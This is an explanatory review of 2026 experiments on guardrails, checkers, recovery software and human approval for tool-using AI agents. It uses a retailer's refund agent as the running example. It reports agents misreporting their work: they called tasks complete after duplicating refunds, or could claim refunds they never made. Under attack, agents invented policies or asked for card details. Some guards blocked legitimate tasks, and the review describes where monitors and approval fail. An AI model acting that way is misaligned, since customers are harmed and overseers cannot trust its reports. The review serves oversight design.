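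Many of these experiments use τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench tasks that Liu used to test injection detectors. A language model plays the customer, an agent handles airline, retail or telecom requests with tools, and software scores the result, mainly by the final state of the database. The airline tools carry out any well-formed call, even one the airline's written policy forbids. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied an agent running GPT-4o mini on these tasks and found that 78% of its failures left wrong data in the database without any error message.

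### A refund rule in LeanGuard

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, wrote policies for τ²-bench in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can also check proofs. Their software intercepts every tool call and runs it only if:

- at least one rule permits this kind of action
- the call meets every requirement that applies to it
- no prohibition applies
- no rule fails because of missing or malformed data

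Suppose the customer paid for the kettle with a card ending in 1111, and the agent proposes to refund the $40 to a card ending in 9034. The table applies a simplified version of LeanGuard's retail requirements.

| Requirement | Evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer has logged in and owns the order | Account and order records | Yes |
| The agent has looked up the order | Log of earlier calls | Yes |
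| The courier has delivered the order | Order record | Yes |
| The customer has confirmed this exact refund | Confirmation record | Yes |
| The refund goes to the original payment method | Order record: card ending in 1111 | No |

The software denies the call if any requirement is unmet. The agent can't satisfy a requirement by claiming that a supervisor approved the refund, because the software accepts only evidence from the database and its own records.

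The retailer could add a rule against refunds larger than the order total. If the total were missing from the database, a poorly written program might treat "the refund exceeds the total" as false and allow a $4,000 payment. LeanGuard treats the missing total as an error and denies the call. It also records each permitted call before running it and keeps the record if the outcome is unknown, so a rule that allows only one refund per order still works after a timeout.

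Sankar and colleagues proved that the software's decisions match the formal meaning of the rules, but not that the rules match the company's policy. A language model helped draft the rules from the benchmark's written policies, and the researchers corrected them by hand.

### Forbidden calls and finished tasks

The researchers ran 278 tasks with each of five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Each model attempted every task without a guard, with a guard that returned a bare denial with no information except that the call had not run, and with a guard whose denial included the broken rule and a hint. Each column of the table covers 1,390 runs.

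| | No guard | Bare denial | Denial with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that changed data | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Task success, all tasks | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Task success, retail | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Task success, airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Task success, telecom | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |

The zeros follow from the design, since LeanGuard runs only the calls its rules permit and the researchers used the same rules to count violations. The 33 is more informative, and it is a minimum because the researchers could not check afterwards whether customers had given the required consent. LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls in the two guarded conditions, but that number overstates the harm it prevented because about a third were attempts to use tools the agent had no permission to use, mostly ones belonging to the simulated customer's phone.

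The 33 forbidden calls occurred in 28 runs, or 2% of the total. When denials came with explanations, the guarded agents finished about 25 fewer tasks than the unguarded ones, a difference that could be due to chance. With bare denials they finished about 53 fewer, which is unlikely to be due to chance. A retailer that considers a forbidden refund 40 times as bad as an unfinished task would accept either loss.

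Most of the lost tasks were in retail. One of LeanGuard's retail rules, which allowed an agent to modify each order only once, was stricter than the benchmark's policy. It stopped 158 calls, so it may account for some of the lost tasks.

Blocking can also raise task success. Reddy and colleagues wrote four short checks for the airline tasks that compared a proposed change with the database before the change ran. With GPT-4o mini, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds showed almost the same gain. The share of tasks that GPT-4o mini completed on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. In a smaller test with GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. Wrongly cancelling a booking leaves the database in the wrong final state, so an agent stopped before it cancels may still complete the task correctly.

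One check produced nearly all of this gain. It blocked 161 cancellations, all correctly. Another check blocked 42 baggage changes, but only two were real violations. Both checks were ordinary deterministic code, so the baggage check made the same kind of mistake consistently.

In the retail runs, the tools already rejected many forbidden calls. Adding checks lowered the success rate from 62.5% to 57.8% over 64 runs, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a programming error that blocked corrected calls. Before writing a rule, the retailer should find out whether its payment service already refuses the same action.

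### What the agent does after a denial

An agent that receives only "denied" has to guess what was wrong. In Sankar and colleagues' experiment, agents repeated the same call and were denied again after 30% of unexplained denials and 22% of explained ones. With explanations, the total number of blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the share of cases in which agents later met the missing requirement and completed the action rose from 5.5% to 9.1%.

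The effect of explanations on task completion is less certain. The success rate was 68.9% with bare denials and 70.9% with explanations, but a difference that large would appear about 13% of the time even if explanations had no effect. Success rose for four of the five models and fell for the largest. With explanations, the largest model failed 43 tasks that it completed with bare denials. In 35 of those failures it never received a denial, so the explanations could not have caused them.

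*MetaPermit* (2026) reports a similar test on 70 cases in which attackers tried to misuse an agent's tools. When the agent was told which condition had failed, it still completed the user's task after half of the denials, more often than with a generic message or no message. No attack succeeded, so the extra detail did not help attackers in these cases.

Different denials need different explanations. The table groups 1,613 of LeanGuard's denials by what the agent would have had to do.

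| What the agent needed | Denials |
|---|---|
| One of its own tools instead | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Different values in the call | 252 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the action was already complete | 191 |
| Nothing, because the policy forbids the action | 153 |

For the last two groups, the message should tell the agent to stop trying. Otherwise the agent may keep going until it reaches its step limit. *MENTOR* (2026) describes this as a common result of existing guards. MENTOR itself suggests an exact call that the policy allows, either a corrected version of the blocked one or a step that has to come first.

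Sankar and colleagues also wrote software that searches for a corrected call. It found a permitted version for 88 of the 252 calls with wrong values, typically in 2 milliseconds. In 64 cases, it changed the destination of a refund to the original payment method, which would also fix the kettle refund. The researchers ran the search after the experiment, so they didn't test whether agents would use the corrections. The retailer should ask the customer again before making the corrected refund, because the earlier confirmation was for a different card.

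### Rules that depend on the conversation

A guardrail can compare an amount with an order total using only the call and the database, but it also needs the conversation to check that the customer agreed to the refund first. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) classified the 43 requirements in τ²-bench's airline policy and found that 29 depended on the conversation or on an earlier lookup.

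Researchers compared ToolGuard, which uses coded rules and does not receive the conversation, with their own checker, a language model that reads the whole conversation, the policy and a checklist. In each test, the checker used the same model as the agent. The table shows the share of 50 airline tasks that each agent completed on all four attempts.

| Agent | No check | Coded rules | Language-model checker |
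|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The coded rules blocked 71% to 79% of the attempted changes, including many legitimate ones, while the language-model checker blocked 37% to 58%. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues ran a simpler version of their checker without access to the conversation. The agent then failed all 104 runs that required a booking change, because the checker could not verify that the customer had agreed.

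Coded rules can check for consent if another part of the system records it. In the LeanGuard experiment, a separate language model simulated a confirmation screen and produced those records, but some were wrong. A real retailer could avoid this source of error with a button that shows the amount and destination and stores the customer's answer.

The language-model checker made mistakes that code would avoid. It approved a payment because the agent said a gift card held enough money, and the booking system then refused the payment. It also rejected "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" because the reply was not just the word "yes". The checker typically delayed an approved call by 8 to 19 seconds, depending on the model, and a smaller checker delayed it by 2.6 seconds. All of these delays exceed Copilot Studio's one-second limit. The retailer could use code to check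 the refund amount and destination, and a language model only for conditions that depend on what the customer said.

### Calls that the agent forgets to make

An agent can also fail by leaving out a necessary action. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 580 simulated tasks in areas including customer service, email and finance. The best combination of model and agent software completed 74.8% of the tasks correctly. The table lists the five kinds of wrong action the researchers recorded, with examples from the retailer's workflow.

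| Failure | Example | Share of a model's failures |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a required call | The agent never looks up the order | 36% to 57% |
| Repeating an unsuitable call | It keeps searching for an order that doesn't exist | 20% to 32% |
| Choosing the wrong tool | It cancels the order instead of refunding it | 13% to 25% |
| Wrong or missing values | It leaves out the order number | 5% to 17% |
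| Wrong order of calls | It pays before checking eligibility | 1% to 4% |

The researchers then added three checks, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran before every tool call. One looked for wrong or missing values, another for steps the agent had skipped, and the third for unnecessary calls. The checks could pass the call, return corrective feedback or block it. After feedback, the agent could revise its plan up to twice. If the problem remained, the software blocked the call permanently and alerted a person, who received the full history and all the feedback.

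With these checks, success rose by 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Safety instructions in the prompt were less effective for every model, with results ranging from a 0.3-point loss to a 5.5-point gain. For Claude Opus 4.5, the checks fixed 30 of the 151 tasks that had failed without them, but caused two of the 429 that had succeeded to fail. The checks added three model calls at each step, and more when the agent had to revise its plan.

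The checks left 121 of those 151 failures in place. One reason may be that they run only when the agent proposes a tool call. A check can catch an agent that tries to pay a refund without looking up the order, but not one that tells the customer the refund is complete without calling any tool. To catch that, the retailer would need another check that compares the final reply with the log of completed actions.

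Claude Sonnet 4.5 also generated the test tasks and judged the results, so its judgements may have favoured the kinds of correction its own checks suggested. Its judgements matched those of human reviewers on 56 of 60 sampled results.

### Coded rules and language-model judges on the same actions

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) compared several checks on the same proposed actions. The AgentTrust system uses 170 coded rules and gives one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. A warning lets the action run, while review sends it to a person or a second policy. If the check itself breaks, the verdict is review.

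Yang wrote 300 test cases while developing the rules and another 630 afterwards, mostly commands a programmer's agent might run. The table shows the results on the second set. A false alarm is any verdict other than "allow" on a safe action, and a miss is an "allow" or "warn" on an action the check should have blocked.

| Check | Correct verdicts | False alarms | Misses | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
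| 50 text patterns | 37.9% | 0.0% | 85.2% | 0.03 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails with DeepSeek-V3 | 55.1% | 98.4% | 0.0% | 4.3 s |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge | 85.1% | 3.2% | 1.7% | 1.3 s |
| AgentTrust's rules | 95.4% | 2.1% | 6.4% | 2 ms |
| AgentTrust's rules plus DeepSeek-V3 | 90.5% | 4.8% | 0.3% | 9 ms |

NeMo Guardrails flagged almost every safe action, while the separate judge, which used the same language model, flagged about 3%. The instructions and surrounding software therefore mattered as much as the model. Yang adapted a NeMo check designed for chatbot messages, so the result is weak evidence of how NeMo would perform with rules written for tools.

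The combined check consulted the language model whenever the rules did not block an action, and took the more severe of the two verdicts. It missed very few dangerous actions but stopped more than twice as many safe ones as AgentTrust's rules alone, so it would save the retailer money only if violations exceeded about 1.1% of actions. With 50 violations among 10,000 actions a day, and the earlier costs of $5 for a wrong block and $200 for a miss, errors would cost about $2,418 a day with the combined check and about $1,685 with the rules alone.

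These figures probably overstate how well AgentTrust performs. Yang added rules after finding cases in the second set that the software had missed, then tested the expanded rules on the same cases. He also labelled the first set himself. More than half of the actions in the second set are dangerous, and few of the cases resemble a CRM update or a refund, which a company would have to cover with its own rules.

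Trained classifiers are harder to compare, because Yang could not reach the service that hosted Llama Guard 3 and has no result for it. Sankar and colleagues tested ToolSafe, which uses a trained guard model, on τ²-bench. Calls that broke LeanGuard's rules changed data in 22 runs with ToolSafe and 28 without a guard, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison favours LeanGuard, since ToolSafe's model was not built to enforce those rules.

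### Harm outside the written rules

LeanGuard's count of zero covers only the rules that the researchers wrote. When a language model judged the same runs against the benchmark's full policies, it flagged 9.7% of unguarded runs and 6.5% of runs with LeanGuard and explanations. The researchers examined the 88 guarded runs that the model flagged. It had flagged some by mistake because it ignored evidence in the database. Others involved real requirements that the rules did not include, such as when to transfer a customer to a human and the need to collect all items before an exchange.

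A policy can also look safe in tests but be too strict for a company to use. On DTap, a collection of simulated attacks on agents, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of attacks made directly by the user from 57.9% to 5.9%. The policy in that test let agents read data but gave them no authority to make sensitive changes. The success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, partly because LeanGuard also denied patient registration in the medical tasks. In telecom, where few legitimate tasks required a change, the success rate on those tasks stayed at about 75%, while that of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

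LeanGuard allowed no call that changed data in any of the 289 attacks that still succeeded. The harm came from the agent's replies, in which it could invent a company policy, misstate a bill or ask for card details under a false pretext. Similarly, a refund rule would not stop the retailer's agent from promising $4,000 in an email. The retailer still needs to check the text of the reply, and the email tool's rule can require a separate detector to pass the message before the tool sends it.

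All of these tests used simulated services, and the τ²-bench experiments also used simulated customers. The retailer can replay its past tool calls through a new rule to count the legitimate refunds it would have blocked. But a replay can't show whether the agent would have corrected a blocked call, repeated it or told the customer that the refund had gone through. To find that out, the retailer has to run complete tasks against test copies of its CRM and orders database, with the rule on and off, and compare the final records and the agent's messages.

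## Experiments on recovery after partial execution

If a check stops the retailer's agent after it has written the case note and set the refund, a person or program has to decide what to repeat, what to undo and what to leave alone. Compensation, idempotency keys and leaving irreversible actions until last all help in theory. In 2026, several groups tested whether agents and the software around them can recover in practice. Most of their tests start with a technical fault, such as a lost reply, and few start with a guardrail blocking an action.

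### Repeating a write after a lost reply

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on workflows in areas such as CRM, payments and messaging. It ran each task twice from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with a fault, to distinguish agents that couldn't recover from agents that couldn't do the task even without a fault. In the main experiment, the service carried out the write but the agent received an error instead of a confirmation.

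Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the tasks without the fault. With it, they reached the right result without duplicating anything in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. When the software repeated any failed call up to three times, 53% of trials ended with a duplicate, such as a second charge. Two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better with the same retry software, with duplicates in 58% of their trials. A stronger model probably can't help much when the software repeats failed calls automatically.

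Recovery depends heavily on when the fault occurs. The table shows how often the newer models recovered on four workflows, again counting only tasks they could complete without a fault.

| Method | Fault before the write | Fault during the write | Fault after the write, before the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Repeat it with an idempotency key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
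| Check first, then repeat if needed | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Repeating a call is safe if nothing has happened. A half-finished write is the hardest case, because neither a repeat nor an idempotency key completes the missing half. Checking before repeating the call worked in only one of the four workflows, a cloud deployment where the check revealed the unfinished service. In a file-upload workflow, the check couldn't detect the partial upload, so the agent uploaded the file again. The retailer would have the same problem if its refund function changed the order record but crashed before requesting the payment.

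Keys had little effect here because only three of the twelve services in the test supported them. When Sah and colleagues added support to all twelve, the newer models recovered in 97% of cases with no duplicates. Most of the remaining failures came from empty or invalid model responses before the agent had called any tool.

### What an agent can find out by checking

Stronger models that manage their own retries do much better, up to a point. Li (2026, *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*) tested nine models in LIMBO, which simulates six services, including billing, email and support tickets. The study covers 25,930 runs, each checked for duplicates against a record of every completed action. When a reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the write in only 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked whether the write had gone through.

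When the timed-out request was still in progress, the lookup ran too early to find it, and the same models duplicated the write in 56% of runs. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating the write still duplicated it. Nearly all of them did so because they had waited for the service's documented search delay, which is unrelated to how long a request can stay in progress. When the network delivered a request twice, the duplicate rate was 74%. In that case the agent received an ordinary success message and had no reason to check.

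Li then added a software guard to four of the models. The guard checks before any repeat, attaches keys where a service accepts them, and stops repeats it can't verify. In another variation, every write accepted a key, whereas normally only two did. The table shows the share of runs with a duplicate.

| Fault | Agent alone | With guard | Keys on every write | Keys and guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
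| Write succeeded, reply lost | 9% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Write succeeded, service returned an error | 21% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Write took effect 90 seconds later | 61% | 68% | 9% | 7% |
| Half of a batch succeeded | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Network delivered the request twice | 74% | 74% | 7% | 0% |

The guard fixes the faults that a lookup can reveal, but not the other two. Keys handle both of those if the agent uses them consistently. In 432 late-request cases, the agent repeated the write with its original key, and none produced a duplicate. In another 56, the first attempt had no key, and 68% produced a duplicate. The retailer's software should therefore attach the key to the first attempt rather than rely on the model to do so.

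If a payment service doesn't accept keys, the retailer can wait before checking, but this works only if the possible delay is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes acted exactly once in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even software that assumed a limit of one hour acted exactly once in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. With keys and the guard, the figure was 94% in a minute and a half.

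Agents duplicated 13% of the writes they had no way to look up, compared with about 30% of the unprotected writes they could look up. Without a lookup, they usually asked a human operator. Li's simulated operator always knew the truth, but an employee of the retailer might look at the same empty payment record as the agent and approve a second refund.

In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. The retailer would have to check the payment service's records for double refunds, since the agent would rarely report them.

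Every LIMBO task in the main experiment also ended with an instruction to do everything exactly once. Without that instruction, the strongest models behaved the same, but the weaker and faster ones duplicated more. Automatic retries beneath the model were harmful here too, cutting the share of runs that did everything exactly once from 72% to 50%. Many software libraries retry by default, and this is one of the easier things for the retailer to check.

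### Choosing the next step when the outcome is unknown

An agent that can't tell whether a refund went through can query the service, wait, repeat the request, compensate or hand the case to a person. Zhu and colleagues built software to help it choose. The software keeps a list of every situation that fits the evidence, for example that the refund never arrived, that it is still in progress, or that the customer has the money. It rules out any action that would newly break a rule in even one of those situations, however unlikely. A planner then looks up to six steps ahead and recommends one of the permitted actions.

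In the main experiment, two small open models each attempted 29 cases twice, once with the planner's advice and once without, which gives 58 pairs. Only the advice differed. The model received the same evidence both times, and the software rejected forbidden actions in both attempts. The models reached 30 certified completions with advice and 9 without it. A completion was certified only if the goal was met, and would stay met, in every situation still on the list. Advice also reduced unsafe proposals from 317 to 123. The gain came entirely from eight of the 19 task types, and the two conditions tied on the other eleven.

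The retailer may not need a planner to get this benefit. In a separate test without language models, the planner certified 28 of 37 cases. Three simpler policies each certified 28 as well, including a fixed set of rules that queries the service and waits before doing anything else. The planner took 9.5 seconds to choose actions across the 37 cases, while the simpler policies each took about 0.14 seconds. Advice from the fixed rules might have helped the language models just as much as the planner's did, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

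Both tests also rely on a fault model that no real payment service supplies. For each operation, the model lists the possible starting states and, for each state, whether every later attempt would succeed, what reply it would return and how long it would take. The software is given this full list, but not which alternative is real. For the retailer's refund, the list would have to specify in advance that the first request either failed or will pay out within 20 seconds, and that a second attempt would fail but a third would work. The researchers chose the probabilities themselves and treated faults in different operations as independent, although one network outage can affect both the CRM and the payment service. If the true outcome is missing from the list, an action that the software classifies as safe may still pay the customer twice.

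### Atomix: holding the email until the run can finish

Atomix, the system by Mohammadi and colleagues that sorts tool effects by whether they can be undone, tries to keep a run from reaching an awkward halfway state. For the retailer's agent, it would work in four steps:

1. Record the effects. Each tool has an adapter, a short piece of code that labels the tool's effect and names the records it touches. The case note and the refund field are reversible, so those writes run immediately. Atomix holds the email and tells the agent that it is queued.
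2. Close the list. When every call has returned, the surrounding software declares the list complete. Any later addition aborts the run.
3. Wait for earlier work. If another run that started earlier is still changing the same order, Atomix waits for it to finish. If that run changes something the agent has already read, Atomix aborts and tries again.
4. Commit or abort. A commit sends the email and makes the other changes final. An abort discards the email and compensates for the note and the refund in reverse order.

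A guardrail would apply its verdict through Atomix's "pre-commit hook", a developer-supplied function that is called just before the commit and can veto the whole run. Atomix doesn't check content itself. In 22 attempts to commit something invalid, it committed all 22 without a hook and none with one.

However, the hook runs too late to prevent some violations. Reversible writes run immediately, so a card number in the case note is already in the CRM when the hook examines it, and an employee may have read it. The retailer would still have to check the note before writing it, or label the note as an effect to hold.

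Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on 30 retail tasks from τ-bench with GPT-4.1, making 30% of tool calls fail at random. Atomix finished 57% of the tasks cleanly, meaning with no duplicates or leftover changes. Six alternatives, including compensation alone, finished between 0% and 7%. A seventh, checkpoint replay, which restores the workflow's saved state and runs the steps again, finished 53%, one task fewer than Atomix. The two were again statistically tied in a larger comparison of 114 runs each, with fewer faults.

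The researchers call their failure rate a "stress knob", and it is much higher than a working business would tolerate. When each call fails 30% of the time, a task with ten calls has less than a 3% chance of running without a fault. If one call in 1,000 failed, 99% of such tasks would run without one, and the methods would produce similar results. The experiment helps to rank methods when faults are frequent, but the retailer can't use it to predict how many complaints would go wrong. The same applies to UndoBench and LIMBO, which also introduce faults deliberately.

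### Why the email result depends on labels

A separate experiment used a workflow that ended in an email. The researchers gave each method 500 valid emails and 500 that it should not send because the run had to abort. The runs had to abort for five reasons, with 100 trials each: a failed tool, a timeout, outdated information, a plan that the software had dropped in favour of another, and a veto before the commit, which is the closest of the five to a guardrail block. Every method sent all the valid emails.

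| Method | Invalid emails sent (of 500) | Sent despite a veto (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 | 0 |
| Compensation alone | 400 | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 | 0 |
| No protection | 500 | 100 |
| Atomix with the email mislabelled | 300 | 0 |

Atomix's zero is a good result, although two other methods matched it with more code written specifically for the email tool. The last column is less impressive for a retailer interested mainly in guardrail blocks, because every method with any protection stopped the vetoed emails. Atomix did better than compensation and replay only in the other four causes, where an email goes out before the run fails.

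Atomix holds an email only because its adapter labels the email as irreversible. With the wrong label, 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out. None of those 300 came from the veto trials, but the retailer shouldn't rely on that surprising result, because under Atomix's own rules an email labelled as reversible is sent as soon as the agent calls the tool, before the hook runs.

Even with correct labels, Atomix can leave a run partly complete. If a run ends with both a payment and an email, Atomix releases them one after the other. If the payment goes through and the email service then fails permanently, the customer has the money but no explanation. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that software running on top of the services can't prevent this, because the services themselves would have to support a joint commit.

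### Cordon: checking the whole task before it takes effect

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back even the reversible writes that Atomix lets through at once. File changes go into a shadow copy that only the agent can read, and outgoing messages go into an outbox. Cordon also records which earlier results the agent used to produce each later one. At the end of the task it checks everything together, then either applies the changes and releases the messages or discards them all.

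Checking the task as a whole can reveal a leak that no single step shows. In the paper's example, an agent reads a log containing a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a Slack message from the summary. Reading logs and writing to Slack are both allowed. A detector that searches the message for the key may miss it if the summary has changed the key's form, but Cordon's record still connects the message to the secret. The retailer's equivalent would be an address that passes from another customer's order, through the model's summary, into a reply.

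Cordon's experiments test forbidden actions rather than broken connections, so they are the closest match to a guardrail block. In 45 risky workflows, an unprotected agent carried out the harmful action every time. Existing kinds of defence stopped 14 and detected another five too late, while Cordon stopped all 45. However, Chen and colleagues designed the workflows around risks that spread over several steps, which Cordon is designed to catch. They also tested each workflow against only one kind of existing defence, so a company that combines several might well stop more than 14.

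In 15 trials of scripted failures, Cordon's undo restored every file, typically in about 4 milliseconds, and the task could continue each time. Cleaning up with Git, the standard tool for tracking code changes, let the task continue in 12 of 15 trials at best, partly because Git didn't restore file permissions.

However, these trials concern files on a machine that Cordon controls. The retailer's CRM belongs to another company, and Cordon can't make a shadow copy of it. Cordon would have to hold the case note in the outbox like an email, and the agent would have to continue without confirmation that the CRM had accepted it.

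Cordon slowed risky tasks moderately, from an average of 26 seconds to 31 seconds when a person approved the flagged actions. On ordinary τ-bench tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon (90%) as without it (87.5%).

### Undoing completed steps from a log

A system can't always hold back every action, since an agent may need a result such as a booking number before it can write its reply. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) lets actions run and logs them. When a tool fails, RAC first retries it if the fault looks temporary, then uses a language model to find an alternative tool. If neither works, RAC goes through the log in reverse, calls the matching undo tool for each completed action, and reports to the agent what it has undone.

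RAC can take these pairs of tools, such as "book flight" and "cancel flight", from the developer's settings or the tool's description. If neither specifies a pair, RAC uses a language model to infer it. Ordinary code performs the undo, so the agent doesn't have to keep a record of what it did.

On τ²-bench, success rose from 82% with a plain agent to 97% with RAC in the airline tasks, from 90% to 100% in retail, and from 45% to 99% in telecom. A run also counted as a success if the agent declined the task and left no partial changes behind. SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans its compensations in advance, scored about as well as RAC on this measure, but it completed only 2% of the telecom tasks, compared with 99% for RAC.

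The researchers also wrote a harder scenario, in which an agent books flights for three people and the third booking always fails, so the agent has to cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs. A plain agent succeeded in none, even when it was instructed to clean up after a failure. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with the more capable GPT-5.4, RAC failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to show whether the stronger model was worse at this task. The comparison with SagaLLM is also uncertain, because Perera and colleagues couldn't get its published code to work and repaired it themselves.

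A more serious weakness for the retailer is that RAC treats an action as having no side effects if it can't find a tool to undo it. This is reasonable for printing a line on a screen but wrong for sending an email. Suppose the agent emails "We have refunded $40" and a later step fails. RAC would take back the refund, find no way to unsend the email, and treat the rollback as complete, even though the customer would still have an email confirming the refund.

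Recovery software can't create an undo that the service doesn't offer, and many systems don't provide one. In a 2026 survey, only 27 of 435 works exposed any rollback.

### A blocked message is not a broken tool

Recovery software built for technical faults could respond badly to a guardrail. Suppose the retailer's email tool blocks a reply because it contains another customer's phone number, and reports the block to RAC as an error. RAC might mistake the error for a temporary fault and retry, and the detector might miss the number this time. RAC might then try an alternative tool, such as one that sends text messages and has no guardrail. If that fails too, RAC rolls back the whole run, because it can't undo only part of it, and the customer loses a correct refund.

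Perera and colleagues did not test this case, but these responses follow from the order of steps in RAC. All three make sense when a server is down, but for a blocked reply, the retailer would probably want to keep the refund and send a fixed message instead. Atomix and Cordon wouldn't try another way to send the text, but an abort in either system would withdraw the refund along with the email, unless the retailer treats them as separate tasks.

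The retailer therefore has to handle blocks separately from errors. The email tool could return "blocked" as a normal result with a reason attached, and the workflow could use that reason to decide what to do about the refund. None of these experiments measured how well an agent, or the software around it, makes that decision.

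## Human review and reported incidents: evidence from the field

Several of the remedies so far end with an employee approving a refund, rewriting a reply or taking over a half-finished case. How much protection this gives depends on which actions a company sends to employees and how carefully they review them.

### How many companies keep a person involved

In a widely repeated survey result, 85% of executives whose organisations use AI agents said some of their systems act without real-time human involvement. Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP* attributes the figure to a 2026 survey of large US companies by the consultancy EY, probably the survey of senior AI executives that EY (2026) announced on 15 September. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) gives that survey's sample as 202 people, so the 85% could easily be five percentage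 points too high or too low.

Other surveys seem to contradict that finding. Express Computer's *Genpact and HFS Research* reports that nearly 80% of organisations run their agents in supervised modes, with people approving most actions. In CPA Practice Advisor's *AI is Scaling Faster Than Accountability, Grant Thornton Survey Finds*, 95% of respondents don't let agents make high-stakes decisions without human review.

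The retailer could truthfully agree with all three. Its agent looks up orders unsupervised, so *some* of its systems act alone. Employees approve the agent's notes, emails and refunds, which may be *most* of its actions, and a manager approves every *high-stakes* refund. Shortening the EY figure to "85% of companies let agents act alone" would leave out that people at these companies may still approve most of what the agents do.

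In a larger survey, the research firm Vanson Bourne asked 3,600 business decision-makers about five categories of AI. More than half said their AI could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no approval. But the categories include predictive analytics and older process automation, some of which never writes to a customer's record. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) also points out that the respondents were describing what they believed their teams were running.

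EY's second survey, published on 3 December (EY, 2026), is closer to the retailer's concern. Of 1,754 senior leaders at organisations that use agents, 21% said agents could initiate financial transactions. While 62% said capable human judgement covered most or all of their agents, only 23% said they applied it consistently to every agent.

### What the person is asked to approve

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviews how people control agents, using material published up to April 2026. It found approval requests in 15 of 21 production systems and 4 of 26 security plugins, but only 5 of 59 academic papers. Many of the systems are coding tools, so the last column of the table gives equivalents for the retailer.

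| What the person approves | Examples in the review | Retailer's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| One command or tool call | Claude Code, Manus, ChatGPT Actions | A $40 refund |
| Several related actions together | IsolateGPT, a research system | The note, refund and email for one complaint |
| A plan, before work begins | Devin | "Check the order, refund it, reply" |
| A change, with old and new versions | Claude Code's file edits | The old and new text of a CRM field |
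| Wider permission | Codex, Gemini CLI | Access to the payment system |

Systems most often ask people to approve a single command or call, and these requests usually include the least information. By default, ChatGPT Actions and Manus ask little more than whether to allow the action, and Claude Code shows the raw command. Comparisons of old and new versions are much more informative, but systems mostly show them only for file edits. An employee who has to approve "update_order(1182, 4000)" can only guess unless the order total appears beside it.

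Most systems let the person only approve or reject an action, often with an option to remember the answer. The review cites LangChain, a library for building agents, as an example of a system that also lets the person edit the action, as UiPath's escalation does. If an employee reduces a $4,000 refund to $40, the new value should go through the guardrail again, because the employee can also mistype. If the agent's draft email still promises $4,000, it needs the same correction.

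Remembering a person's answers reduces the number of approval requests, but each remembered approval permanently widens what the agent can do without asking. Another approach is to confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated area where mistakes do little damage, and have it ask only when it needs to act outside. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of 84% fewer requests in Claude Code with sandboxing. This approach suits editing files on a programmer's machine better than issuing refunds, which must take effect outside the sandbox.

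The researchers favoured a third approach, in which software estimates the risk of each action and requests human approval only for the dangerous ones. In one experiment, it stopped every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%. They found no production system that had adopted it, and wrote that no deployed system relied on a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe. That changed within months, when Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans on 14 August 2026. A classifier now allows or blocks each tool call, and approval requests resume only after it has blocked three calls in a row or twenty in a session.

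### How many mistakes reviewers catch

Anthropic published the most detailed data on how people answer requests to approve an AI's actions, though it had a commercial reason to replace those requests. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see many requests stop reading them closely. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests to run an action but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents.

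Neither number measures how well people review. If 3% of commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 97%. A user may also reject a safe plan because they would have done the work differently. To find out how many bad requests people catch, someone has to insert requests known to be bad.

Anthropic studied human review with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

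| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, the testers caught six, or about 5%. Adding the testers as a second line of defence behind the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, which is probably a far smaller gain than a company expects when it adds human approval.

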